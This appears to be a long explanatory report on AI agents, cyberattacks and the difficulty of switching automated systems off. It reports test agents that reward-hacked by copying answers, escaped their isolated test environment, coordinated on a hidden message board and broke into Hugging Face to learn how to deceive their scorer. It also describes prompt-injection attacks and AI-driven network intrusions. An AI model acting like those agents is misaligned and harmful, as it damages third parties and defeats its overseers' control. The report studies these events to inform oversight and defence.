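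The claim that agents exceeded their instructions rests mostly on unnamed sources at the banks, which are badly placed to judge it. A bank that sees a $500 transfer doesn't know what the customer told the agent to do. Often it can't even tell that an agent was involved, because software that logs in with a customer's password has all the customer's permissions and the bank keeps no separate record of what it did. Schwab has also blocked few attempts, "tens and twenties" each week according to its chief executive, Rick Wurster, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*.

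Read-only access avoids much of the problem. An agent with this permission can look at balances and past transactions, and might tell the parents that they spend too much on restaurants, but it can't make payments. This also makes it less useful, since it can't take over the household bills. *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) describes a middle course at the German firm Scalable Capital, which lets customers place trades through AI models but requires a person to approve each trade and doesn't let the models withdraw money.

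### Who would bear a loss?

In the United States, Regulation E protects consumers against many unauthorised electronic transfers. But it excludes transfers by someone the consumer gave the means of access to an account, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person no longer has permission. SHAZAM's *Reg E and Unauthorized EFT Claims* gives the example of a friend who offers to fetch an ingredient for dinner and adds a few things for himself. Wipfli's *Regulation E consumer liability* states that the consumer is fully liable when someone she has authorised exceeds that authority.

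If the same rule covers software, a customer whose agent sends $500 instead of $50 must bear the loss. But lawmakers wrote the rule with people in mind, and regulators think the law may need clarifying. Meanwhile, Wells Fargo's terms from 24 November treat every transaction by a customer's agent as the customer's own, and JPMorgan's will do the same from January 2027. Citi, PNC and Citizens have made similar changes. Citi's own AI tools are exempt, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, so a customer's protection depends partly on whose agent made the mistake.

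These terms do not automatically override federal consumer law, as Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) points out. For now nobody can be sure who would pay when a rogue agent makes a transfer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in September that AI developers should be liable for what they build, but Rebekah Jurata, a nominee for a senior post at the US Treasury, later declined to tell a Senate committee who should pay.

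### The money the banks would lose

Banks have another reason to dislike these agents. A household that keeps $10,000 in a checking account at the national average rate of about 0.1% earns $10 a year. An agent told to look after the family's money might move it to an account that pays 3.3% to 5%, where it would earn $330 to $500. Torsten Sløk, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, has warned that agents doing this for millions of households could cause an "agentic bank run", in which banks lose the cheap deposits that fund their loans.

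JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost about $47 billion a year, close to half the three banks' combined earnings, according to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts*. Pan (2026), in *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk*, reports both the fear that AI agents will move such deposits and the view of Wells Fargo's chief, Charlie Scharf, that this fear is "completely overdone" because customers can already move their money quickly online. Scharf is right that the option is old, but most people never get round to using it, and an agent would move the money for them.

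Banks have real security worries, but the $47 billion also gives them a reason to block outside agents. They may worry most about an agent that does exactly what its user wants. A bank that cared only about security would presumably let an approved agent move savings to a competitor if the customer consented to each payment. Bank of America says it is working with AI companies to make sure a human authorises money that leaves an account, which may lead to such an arrangement. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* reports that JPMorgan is building its own service for moving cash.

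### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

A different problem arises when an agent takes a stand-in for what its users want too seriously. OpenAI's engineers encountered about 1,200 such agents in July 2026 while running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to find and use a weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, on isolated virtual computers without internet access.

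Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents rarely gave up, and some that were stuck on such tasks found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service, then a way to reach the internet. From there, they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers, and ran their own code on dozens of its servers. In a separate episode, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems.

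Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the other is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they count more than 70,000 messages and files on the improvised board and about 700 agents in the attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, but the three say nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it. They didn't check OpenAI's own report.

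The agents were trying to get a passing score. They had worked out how to produce the hidden answers without solving the tasks, but their reasoning shows that they expected the automated scorer to check how they had got them. They had read about such a check in a published paper on the test. So they looked for ways to deceive the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

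OpenAI's training had encouraged some of this. In one training run, an agent that had to recreate a software package obtained the original, copied it and received a high reward. The score was a proxy for skill, as a click is for satisfaction. The agents also influenced one another. One recognised that it should not touch an outside company's systems, but did so after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack quickly joined in.

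OpenAI staff had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw one agent using a message board and others reaching the internet. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the board, but they decided the test could go on, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents overloaded the shared service, and engineers wiped the board when they rebuilt it. The agents had a new board running by 8 July. The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring produced an alert on 19 July, and staff connected the company's agents to the attack the next day.

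The break-in was therefore detected nine days after it began, and about eight weeks after the behaviour was first seen. In Chin and colleagues' terms, OpenAI succeeded at sensing in May but failed at deciding. The company has since claimed that its current monitors, which read agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That claim may be overstated, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from this investigation.

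Hong reports a smaller case in which AI agents again gained unauthorised access to someone else's system, this time a public statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI has apologised to the Australian government. A statistics portal is a far less sensitive target than a company's servers.

### Bad training, or the start of something larger?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, cited the Hugging Face attack in an essay urging the industry to slow down. He wrote that a swarm of AI agents able to take over the entire internet could be only six to 12 months away, according to Gulf News. He also warned that a network of such agents could cause billions of dollars in damage.

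Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, disagrees with this account of the incident. He said the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and communicated because training had rewarded them for it. He also called the test environment's security extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, of the security company SentinelOne, blames negligence, not a super-capable AI going rogue. He sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, so he has no obvious reason to criticize the company harshly.

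Misra's point is less reassuring than it sounds. A ranker that shows the daughter post A also does what its developers built it to do. If training rewards cheating, an agent that cheats is following its objective, but that objective isn't what its developers wanted. OpenAI accepts much of the criticism, since it blames its training, missing safeguards and slow response. So the two sides agree on much of what went wrong in July and disagree mainly about how easily companies can fix it.

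If Misra and Guerrero-Saade are right, such incidents should become rarer once companies stop rewarding cheating and isolate their tests properly, even as models improve, and should happen mostly in tests run without the usual protections. If Amodei is right, careful companies will have them too, because agents will get better at finding weaknesses faster than defenders can remove them, and the incidents will grow. His dates put the danger between March and September 2027. A quiet year would not refute him, because he wrote about what a swarm could do, not what it would do.

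One of OpenAI's measurements supports the critics. When it repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT in normal use, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. But the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in an environment that OpenAI says it had tested. Better isolation would have helped, but it would have required more than fixing a known flaw. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during tests. This could reflect carelessness at three companies or a more general problem.

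Taking over the internet would require much more than July's agents managed. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technology, says it might begin with an agent renting or stealing computing power elsewhere, so that its developer could no longer turn it off. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, calls the idea of models popping up around the world completely unrealistic for now, because the most capable ones need massive data centres and few places could host them. He would worry more if there were evidence that a model could copy itself onto other systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still running in OpenAI's own test, and the company could begin shutting them down once it understood what they were doing.

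## How can outsiders turn these systems against the people who use them?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were pursuing a test score, and nobody had told them to attack. Most intruders, though, are people who want money or secrets, or who work for a hostile government. They can use the power of an existing bank or electricity grid without building one, because its systems will carry out orders that seem to come from the right person.

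### Four ways in

Suppose a thief wants the family's rent money. He could steal somebody's access by tricking them into revealing a password or by exploiting a flaw in internet-facing software. He then has the permissions of whoever he is impersonating. The parents' password opens one account, while a bank employee's might open thousands. Most attacks start like this. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports figures from the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) showing that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with a flaw in a public-facing application, a phishing message, a misused account or an exploited remote service.

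The thief could also break into one of the bank's suppliers. Customers trust a supplier's updates and logins, so one break-in may give the thief a way into all of their systems. Attackers recently misused the credentials of a backup service, ConnectWise Cloud Backup, to try to sign in to the Microsoft 365 systems of more than 2,250 organisations, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks*. That figure counts every organisation targeted, whether or not the attackers got in.

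Makers of vehicles and industrial machines often keep a connection to what they have sold so that they can update and diagnose it. A maker that turned hostile, or whose government ordered it to interfere, could without breaking in use this connection to change anything an update can change, on every connected machine at once.

AI agents are open to a newer kind of attack called prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes hostile text for instructions. The parents' agent has to read bills, emails and web pages. The language model inside it receives the parents' instructions and the text of a bill as one sequence of words, and it cannot reliably tell which words to follow. If an attacker puts a command in a bill, the agent might therefore carry it out. The attacker could then use the agent's permissions without learning a password. He may obtain private information if the agent can only read,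 or money if it can make payments.

In 2025 the security company Aim Security showed that a single email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant disclose a company's internal data, even if nobody clicked on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers. Later that year the NCSC warned that developers may never be able to remove the underlying weakness completely.

Requiring a person to approve each action helps, but not always. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe a hypothetical electricity company whose engineers consult an AI assistant. An attacker alters a document that the assistant relies on, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching operation. An engineer short of time accepts the advice because it looks like normal procedure.

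### A bank, a grid and a car

In February 2016, thieves used stolen access to Bangladesh's central bank to send 35 payment orders through SWIFT, the network banks use to send one another instructions. They ordered the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to pay out $951 million of Bangladesh's reserves. SWIFT worked properly, since the messages came from a bank that was entitled to send them. The thieves had also tampered with the software that would have shown staff what was happening, and they sent the orders just before a weekend.

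The New York Fed carried out five orders, worth $101 million. It held back the rest, partly because they included a street name, Jupiter, that matched the name of a company on a sanctions list. Another bank queried the misspelt name of a recipient, and $20 million came back from Sri Lanka. The other $81 million reached the Philippines, where most of it disappeared through casinos. Bangladesh recovered only about $15 million of that in the first few years. American prosecutors later charged North Korean hackers, and SWIFT introduced compulsory security rules for its members.

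The attack on Ukraine's grid came on 23 December 2015, about six weeks before the theft. Intruders used stolen credentials to take over control computers at three regional electricity companies, and some staff watched the cursors move on their screens. The intruders disconnected at least 30 substations and cut off about 225,000 customers. They also wiped computers and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers couldn't report the outage. Staff drove to the substations and closed the circuit breakers by hand, which restored power within one to six hours. The companies ran parts of their networks manually for months afterwards.

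American prosecutors blamed Russian military intelligence. A year later, attackers cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour with software that automated some of the switching. In December 2025, other attackers damaged control equipment at about 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, but the farms kept generating electricity.

The best-known takeover of a car was a demonstration by two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, in July 2015. From Miller's house, they took control of a Jeep Cherokee through its mobile connection while the journalist Andy Greenberg drove it on a motorway in St Louis. They turned on the wipers and radio, then disabled the transmission so that the accelerator no longer worked. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles three days after Greenberg published his account, and it posted many owners a USB stick with the repair. The mobile operator also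 blocked the route the researchers had used.

Since July 2024 the European Union has required makers of all new cars to manage such risks. Many cars can now receive repairs over the air, so their makers don't have to post USB sticks, but this also gives the makers a permanent connection to them.

### The buses in the mountain

In 2025 Ruter, which runs Oslo's public transport, tested two electric buses inside a mountain, shielded from outside signals, to learn what outsiders could do to them. EMTA's *Comprehensive safety testing for cyber risks of electric buses in Oslo* (2025) reports that Yutong, the Chinese maker of one bus, could reach its battery and power controls over a mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. The cameras had no internet connection. The other bus, a three-year-old Dutch VDL, cannot receive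 wireless updates, so its maker has no such access and can't repair it remotely. Ruter has about 300 Chinese-built electric buses, according to TVP World.

The tests established that Yutong has access, but Ruter did not report that the company had ever tried to stop a bus. According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, Yutong says that its updates don't affect steering, propulsion or braking and that it sends them only with the operator's approval, but that safeguard depends on Yutong following its own rule.

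A hidden function with no use in maintenance, or a command sent against the operator's wishes, would be evidence of an intention to interfere. electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025) treats the loose integration of the bus's systems as a sign that nobody had tried to hide a backdoor. This is weak evidence of innocence, because Ruter mentions the loose integration for a different reason, that it leaves only one connection to guard. RSIS's *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), by contrast, says Ruter found the buses to be a national security risk, which goes further than Ruter's own account.

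The ability alone still gives Ruter good reason to act. Intentions can change during the life of a bus, and a third party could take over the vendor's access. Experts had already found flaws, since repaired, in an update platform that lists Yutong as a customer. Ruter is building firewalls to keep control local, and Fortune (2025) reports that Ruter will set stricter security requirements.

### What AI does to the price of an attack

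The attacks in Bangladesh and Ukraine took skilled people months to prepare. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how much of such work AI can do alone. One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first looking around to taking full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

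AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version finished the test in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10.

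The test was easier than a real attack because AISI gave the model access to a small network, nobody was defending it, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. An attacker who can keep trying, and who succeeds 3 times in 10, pays for only about 3.3 attempts per success on average. But on a live network, the first failure might alert the owner and end the attack.

AISI then spent five months building a harder test, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the median cost of a run as $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which took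 15.4 hours. The fastest run cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Zero Energy also differs from a defended live network. Its computers had automatic protection, but there were no security staff to respond. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' defences, the software lacked recent security updates, and there were no cloud services or real users. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems earlier than AISI intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautions that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. An earlier evaluation by the security company Irregular, *Assessing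 GPT-6 Astra*, found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

For now, developers can refuse dangerous requests and watch for misuse. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that Haigh expects open-weight models with these abilities to appear in 2027. Anyone could download and run such models, so an attacker would then mainly need computing power and a way into the target system.

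### Attacks on live systems

Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that, as late as September 2026, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. That changed in the autumn. The NCSC has since reported a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks, some of which disrupted services. On 30 November the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said it had responded to numerous incidents at government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. It did not give a number, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*.

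These attackers used software that connects a language model to ordinary hacking tools. The FBI says that users of one such program, ARTEX, sometimes gained privileged access in under three hours, and that one campaign stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. CISA and the NCSC agree that the weaknesses and techniques are old. But the attackers now work faster and can pursue more targets.

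There is less evidence of damage to physical infrastructure. In August American agencies warned of AI-generated programs aimed at Siemens controllers, which run pumps and other machinery. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) describes the attackers as still searching for targets and developing their tools. In November an attack disrupted online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, but regular benefit and pension payments continued, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack, though investigators had not finished. None of these accounts describes an AI-assisted attack that cut off electricity, water or payments.

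### Getting in and staying in

The older cases suggest that a hostile outsider can disrupt a system much more easily than hold it.

| Case | Hidden access beforehand | Time giving orders | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh Bank | About a year | One night | Banks stopped most of the orders, but the thieves kept most of $81 million |
| Ukrainian grid | At least six months | Part of an afternoon | Staff restored power by hand |
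| Jeep | None reported | Minutes | The researchers stopped, and the maker recalled the cars |

Intruders can cause a blackout with one successful set of commands. To stay in charge of the grid, they would have to keep sensing, deciding and acting while its owners tried to remove them. Ashby's law applies to intruders too, so they need a response to everything the owners might do. The intruders in Ukraine could lock engineers out of the computers, but they had no response to an engineer who drove to a substation. Intruders would also need the cooperation of the people who maintain the grid.

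Theft is a partial exception, because a thief who controls a bank's systems for one night may keep the money for good. Ransomware, which encrypts an organisation's files until it pays, can lock the owners out for weeks, but the criminals usually can't run the service themselves.

In 2024 American agencies reported that a group working for the Chinese state had kept access to some infrastructure operators' systems for at least five years. The group stayed hidden by doing very little, and using its access for sabotage would probably have exposed it. An insider might not face this problem. For example, a developer could build a secret loyalty into a system, meaning a hidden disposition to serve one person or group.

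AI could make it easier for attackers to stay in a network, since an agent can respond to countermeasures quickly and at any hour. AISI's tests provide little evidence on this, because The Last Ones ends when the model takes over the network and Zero Energy ends when it recovers one administrator's password data. Irregular tested evasion of defences separately and found almost no progress between models, with average success rates of 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 52% for GPT-6 Astra.

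### The same tools in defenders' hands

A model that can find a flaw can also help repair it. AISI spent two weeks using advanced models to search a test copy of its research platform for flaws. Its staff found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Defenders have some advantages. They can inspect their own code and settings without hiding, they can test a product before selling it, and one repair can protect every customer who installs it.

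Dave Chismon of the NCSC nevertheless expects attackers to benefit more than defenders for now. He cites security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers have technical problems while defenders have political ones. An attacker can let an agent try things and ignore what it breaks, but a hospital or power company needs permission to change a working system and may be unable to patch its oldest machines. Better software also does little to stop an attacker who uses a password that an employee has given away.

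Fixing flaws quickly also carries risks for defenders. Haigh advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours, not days, but CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 reached millions of computers because the company had sent it to everyone at once. Ruter has chosen to delay the signals to its buses so that it can inspect updates first, which will also delay genuine security fixes.

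## Why can people not simply switch the systems off?

In 2006, Fred Baker answered fears about automation by saying that people could always pull the plug, and for most of the systems described so far, they literally could. But stopping a machine is only part of control as Chin and colleagues define it, because the people who relied on the machine still need to be paid and to get home. Switching it off helps them only if somebody notices the problem in time, believes it is real, and has another way to do the machine's job.

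### Too fast to catch

The harm a faulty system does depends on how quickly it does harm and how long people take to notice, decide and act. Suppose the parents' AI agent sends a wrong payment of £50 every ten minutes, and the parents check their account once a day. The agent could make 144 payments, worth £7,200, before they saw any of them. The £50 limit doesn't help much because it applies to each payment separately. A daily cap of £200 would stop the agent after four payments that day, even if the parents hadn't noticed them.

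Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute. Operators of the electricity grid in Spain and Portugal had even less time to react on 28 April 2025, when the grid collapsed completely about half a minute after the first large loss of generation. Power stations were disconnecting automatically to protect their equipment from excessive voltage, and each disconnection tended to push the voltage higher. Engineers install automatic protection because people react too slowly, and it usually works, but here it helped spread the failure.

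An operator can test for this problem by staging a fault without warning its staff. If the staff take longer to contain it than a real fault would take to cause irreparable harm, a manual off switch is not enough. Thapa and colleagues call the time staff take "detection-to-containment latency" and propose it as one of five criteria for judging AI in critical infrastructure.

### Believing the screen

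Even when people have plenty of time to check a machine's output, they may accept it without the checks they would otherwise make, a tendency called automation bias. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced readers were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced readers were misled less often, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

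Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect in a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Half of the doctors could consult correct advice from a language model on six invented cases. The other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. Average diagnostic scores were 85% with the correct advice and 73% with the flawed advice. Neither experiment shows how well the same people would have done on the same cases without advice, so part of each gap may reflect the benefit of good advice rather than the harm from bad advice.

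To test whether staff trust a system too much, its operators can insert known errors and count how many the staff catch. Airport security does something similar by adding images of fake weapons to the X-ray pictures that screeners examine. This is a better test than counting how often staff overrule the system, because if they almost never do, the system may be excellent or nobody may be checking.

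### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained in 1983 why the people who supervise automation are badly placed to intervene when it goes wrong. Her short paper, "Ironies of Automation", dealt mainly with factories, power stations and aircraft. Designers automate the parts of a job they understand well and leave the operator the parts they can't work out how to automate, along with the job of watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

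"Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, pointed out that people are poor at monitoring automatic systems. Experiments had shown that even a motivated person can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so the system is already in serious trouble when a person has to take over.

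Taking over is harder still, because the operator has to diagnose a rare fault and correct it by hand, using skills that have faded while the machine did the work. Bainbridge warned that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them manually, and that their successors might never acquire those skills. She added that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice.

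Recent evidence partly supports her. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those in the three months after. The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the drop.

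Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) tested Bainbridge's worry about successors. They asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to learn an unfamiliar software library, and let half of them use an AI assistant. The assisted group did not finish significantly faster, and in a quiz afterwards they averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. The study covered only one short session, so it doesn't show how much either group would remember after a year at work.

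Skills also fade at different rates. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and progressively switched off its automation. The pilots could still handle the aircraft fairly well, but many struggled to keep track of their position or recognise a failed instrument. An operator that wants to know whether its staff have lost the skill therefore needs to test their mental skills as well as their manual ones, for example by having them run the service manually for a whole shift, at normal volume and with an unexpected fault.

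### When the electricity went

Skilled staff cannot keep a service going without its automated system if there is no longer a fallback. Companies remove fallbacks because they cost money every day and look useless until something breaks. Britain's copper telephone lines, for example, carry enough electricity from the exchange to run a simple phone during a power cut. The old network is due to close in January 2027, and a phone that works through a broadband router stops when the router loses power. The regulator expects phone companies to offer customers who depend on a landline a way to call the emergency services for at least an hour during a power cut.

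The Iberian blackout showed what people could do during most of a day without electricity. *Blackout and System Restoration on the Iberian Peninsula* (Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues, 2025) describes it as one of the most severe disruptions the continental European grid has suffered. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, attributes it to many interacting causes, including poor voltage control and generators that disconnected. The blackout matters here because so many other services stopped with the power, though AI did not cause it.

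When Spain lost power on 28 April 2025, card payments fell by about 55% compared with a similar Monday three weeks earlier (Cremades, Esandi and Pérez, 2025, *The impact of the 28 April 2025 blackout on Spain's payment systems*). The central payment systems kept working, and most card terminals had enough battery for a day. But shops had no power for their tills, scales and invoicing software, and many closed. Small shops lost more than 80% of their card payments at the worst moments. Large shops often had generators, and in the early afternoon they were taking nearly as many payments as usual.

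Some large shops also accepted cards offline. The terminal can check, without contacting the bank, that the chip is genuine and the PIN is correct if the bank has enabled this on the card and set a maximum amount. Bizum, a popular service for sending money by phone, has no offline mode and lost over 75% of its traffic. Fewer than 4% of cash machines had backup power.

Faella and Zamora-Pérez (2025) say in *Keep calm and carry cash*, a study for the European Central Bank (ECB), that cash became the only means of payment for many of those who had it. Withdrawals from cash machines surged in parts of Spain that never lost power. But people could not use cash at shops that had closed because their scales and tills were not working, and the figures from Cremades and colleagues suggest that this was common.

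The Spanish central bank now advises households to keep a cash reserve, according to GPA's *Banco de España advises households to keep a cash reserve* (2026). National authorities in countries such as the Netherlands, Austria and Finland recommend keeping €70 to €100, enough for about three days' essentials, though The Connexion's *European Central Bank recommends keeping €70* attributes this advice to the ECB.

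Phones failed more slowly than lights because mobile masts have batteries, but these ran down during the afternoon. After about five hours, the internet company Cloudflare measured Spanish traffic at about 80% below normal. In many areas the connection did not return until two hours after the electricity. Electric trains stopped where they were, and rescuers and rail staff helped about 35,000 passengers off them. Broadcasters with generators stayed on the air, so people listened to the news on battery radios and in parked cars. Radio was easier to keep going because a station with power at its transmitter can reach anyone with a cheap battery set, whereas a phone call needs every link between two people to work.

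Engineers then had to restore the grid piece by piece. Most power stations need electricity to start, but some, usually hydroelectric ones, can make a "black start" without it. Engineers used these to power small isolated sections of the network, called islands, then added lines and customers gradually to keep supply and demand in balance. They connected the islands to one another and to supplies from France and Morocco.

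Power Peak Digest reports that some of the first attempts to restart the grid failed, but eight electrical islands were running in Spain by 15:30, three hours after the collapse. The main network was working again at 00:22 in Portugal and 04:00 in Spain, though Faella and Zamora-Pérez say some areas were without power for about 22 hours. Normal operation gives operators no practice at black starts, and Digital Substation, a trade publication, argues for compulsory tests every three years.

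Operators should test a service's fallback in the same way. They could switch off the automated version in one town for a day and count how many people still get what they need. This could reveal problems that a written plan would not, such as the emergency phone line and the card terminals using the same mobile network.

### The cost of stopping

An operator that stops a service on purpose causes much of the same harm as a blackout. Suppose a bank is due to pay 100,000 people their wages today and discovers that its software sends one payment in 1,000 to the wrong account. About 100 people will go unpaid if the bank keeps the software running, but stopping it would leave all 100,000 unpaid, at least until engineers find the fault. Continuing looks less harmful, so the bank leaves the faulty software on. If a second payment route could handle all but 50 of the wages, the bank could do less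 harm by stopping the software. Switching a system off is harder to justify when more people depend on it and have no alternative, and their dependence also gives more power to whoever controls the off switch.

Stopping only part of a system causes less disruption than stopping all of it, but staff need to know where the fault is. The Federal Aviation Administration did not know this when it grounded flights in November 2026. An operator will probably struggle to switch its system off if it has never deliberately stopped its service, cannot isolate part of it, or has staff who don't know who is allowed to order a stop.

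A company may also hesitate to switch its systems off because its competitors will keep theirs running. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that firms with strict human oversight will lose to firms that let AI decide more quickly and cheaply. They expect governments to feel the same pressure from military and economic rivals. One could test this in a particular industry by looking at whether firms that keep human checks lose customers, and whether they drop those checks soon after a competitor does.

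### The state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues build an argument on these pressures. They use the term "state of vulnerability" for a situation in which an AI system has, or could get, enough ability and access to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. The argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems will become more capable, including at things that make them hard to control.
2. Companies and governments will gain so much from using them that they will give them more permissions and more sensitive work, even if they are careful at first.
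3. Some system will therefore reach the state of vulnerability, because people gave it the access or because it found a way around its limits.
4. Sooner or later something will go wrong, through misalignment or a simple malfunction. Solving misalignment would not rule out malfunctions.

They conclude that society will very probably lose control unless its safeguards can prevent this indefinitely. They call each deployment "a roll of the dice" because every change to a system's abilities or permissions alters the risk. They present this as theory and give no probabilities. They also note that experts in 2025 appeared to agree that the AI of the time was not capable enough to cause a loss of control.

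The second premise is the easiest to test, because permissions leave records. In February 2026 Anthropic published figures on Claude Code, its programming agent. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, so they seem to watch it work instead of approving each step. Heavy users may have been more trusting from the start, though, and people can usually undo a programming mistake.

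Automated systems do not always gain more access. Several American banks restricted outside agents in autumn 2026, although some were developing or favouring their own tools. Aviation is a clearer example. Aircraft makers have proposed that airliners fly with one pilot at the controls during cruise, which would save airlines money. In 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded that nobody could yet show that this was as safe as having two. Its rules bind every airline it regulates, so none can gain an advantage by switching to one pilot first.

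The premise is therefore plausible as a tendency, strongest where mistakes seem likely to do little harm and no common rule applies. The argument also holds even if only one developer or government goes too far with a sufficiently capable system.

The last step, from "something could go wrong" to "it eventually will", depends on how the risk changes over time. If the chance of a catastrophic fault stays at 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for 50 years is about 61% (0.99^50), and it keeps falling towards zero over longer periods. If better safeguards instead halve the risk every year, starting from 1%, the total risk never exceeds 2%. Stix and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that anyone could prove the risk is zero, but they don't establish that it will stay high enough to make disaster nearly certain.

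The type of malfunction also matters. One example is an old language model that, when asked about a very rare string of characters, explained the word "distribute" instead. Most faults like this make a system useless, and a useless system does not interfere with repairs. The Iberian grid failed on a huge scale, but engineers had it running again within a day. A malfunction people could not undo would have to leave the system working well enough to keep doing harm, or destroy something they could not replace.

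### What if nobody needs people?

Gradual disempowerment can happen without any malfunction. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People can influence them openly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so they have to keep people fairly healthy, educated and content. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has applied in every society so far.

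AI could remove a government's need for its people's cooperation. Suppose a government raises £80 of every £100 in tax from people's wages and spending, and the rest from highly automated companies. A general strike threatens most of its income, so it has to listen to the strikers. If automated companies later provide £95 of every £100, the same strike threatens only £5. Police officers and soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, but a government with machines that carry out its orders would not need their consent.

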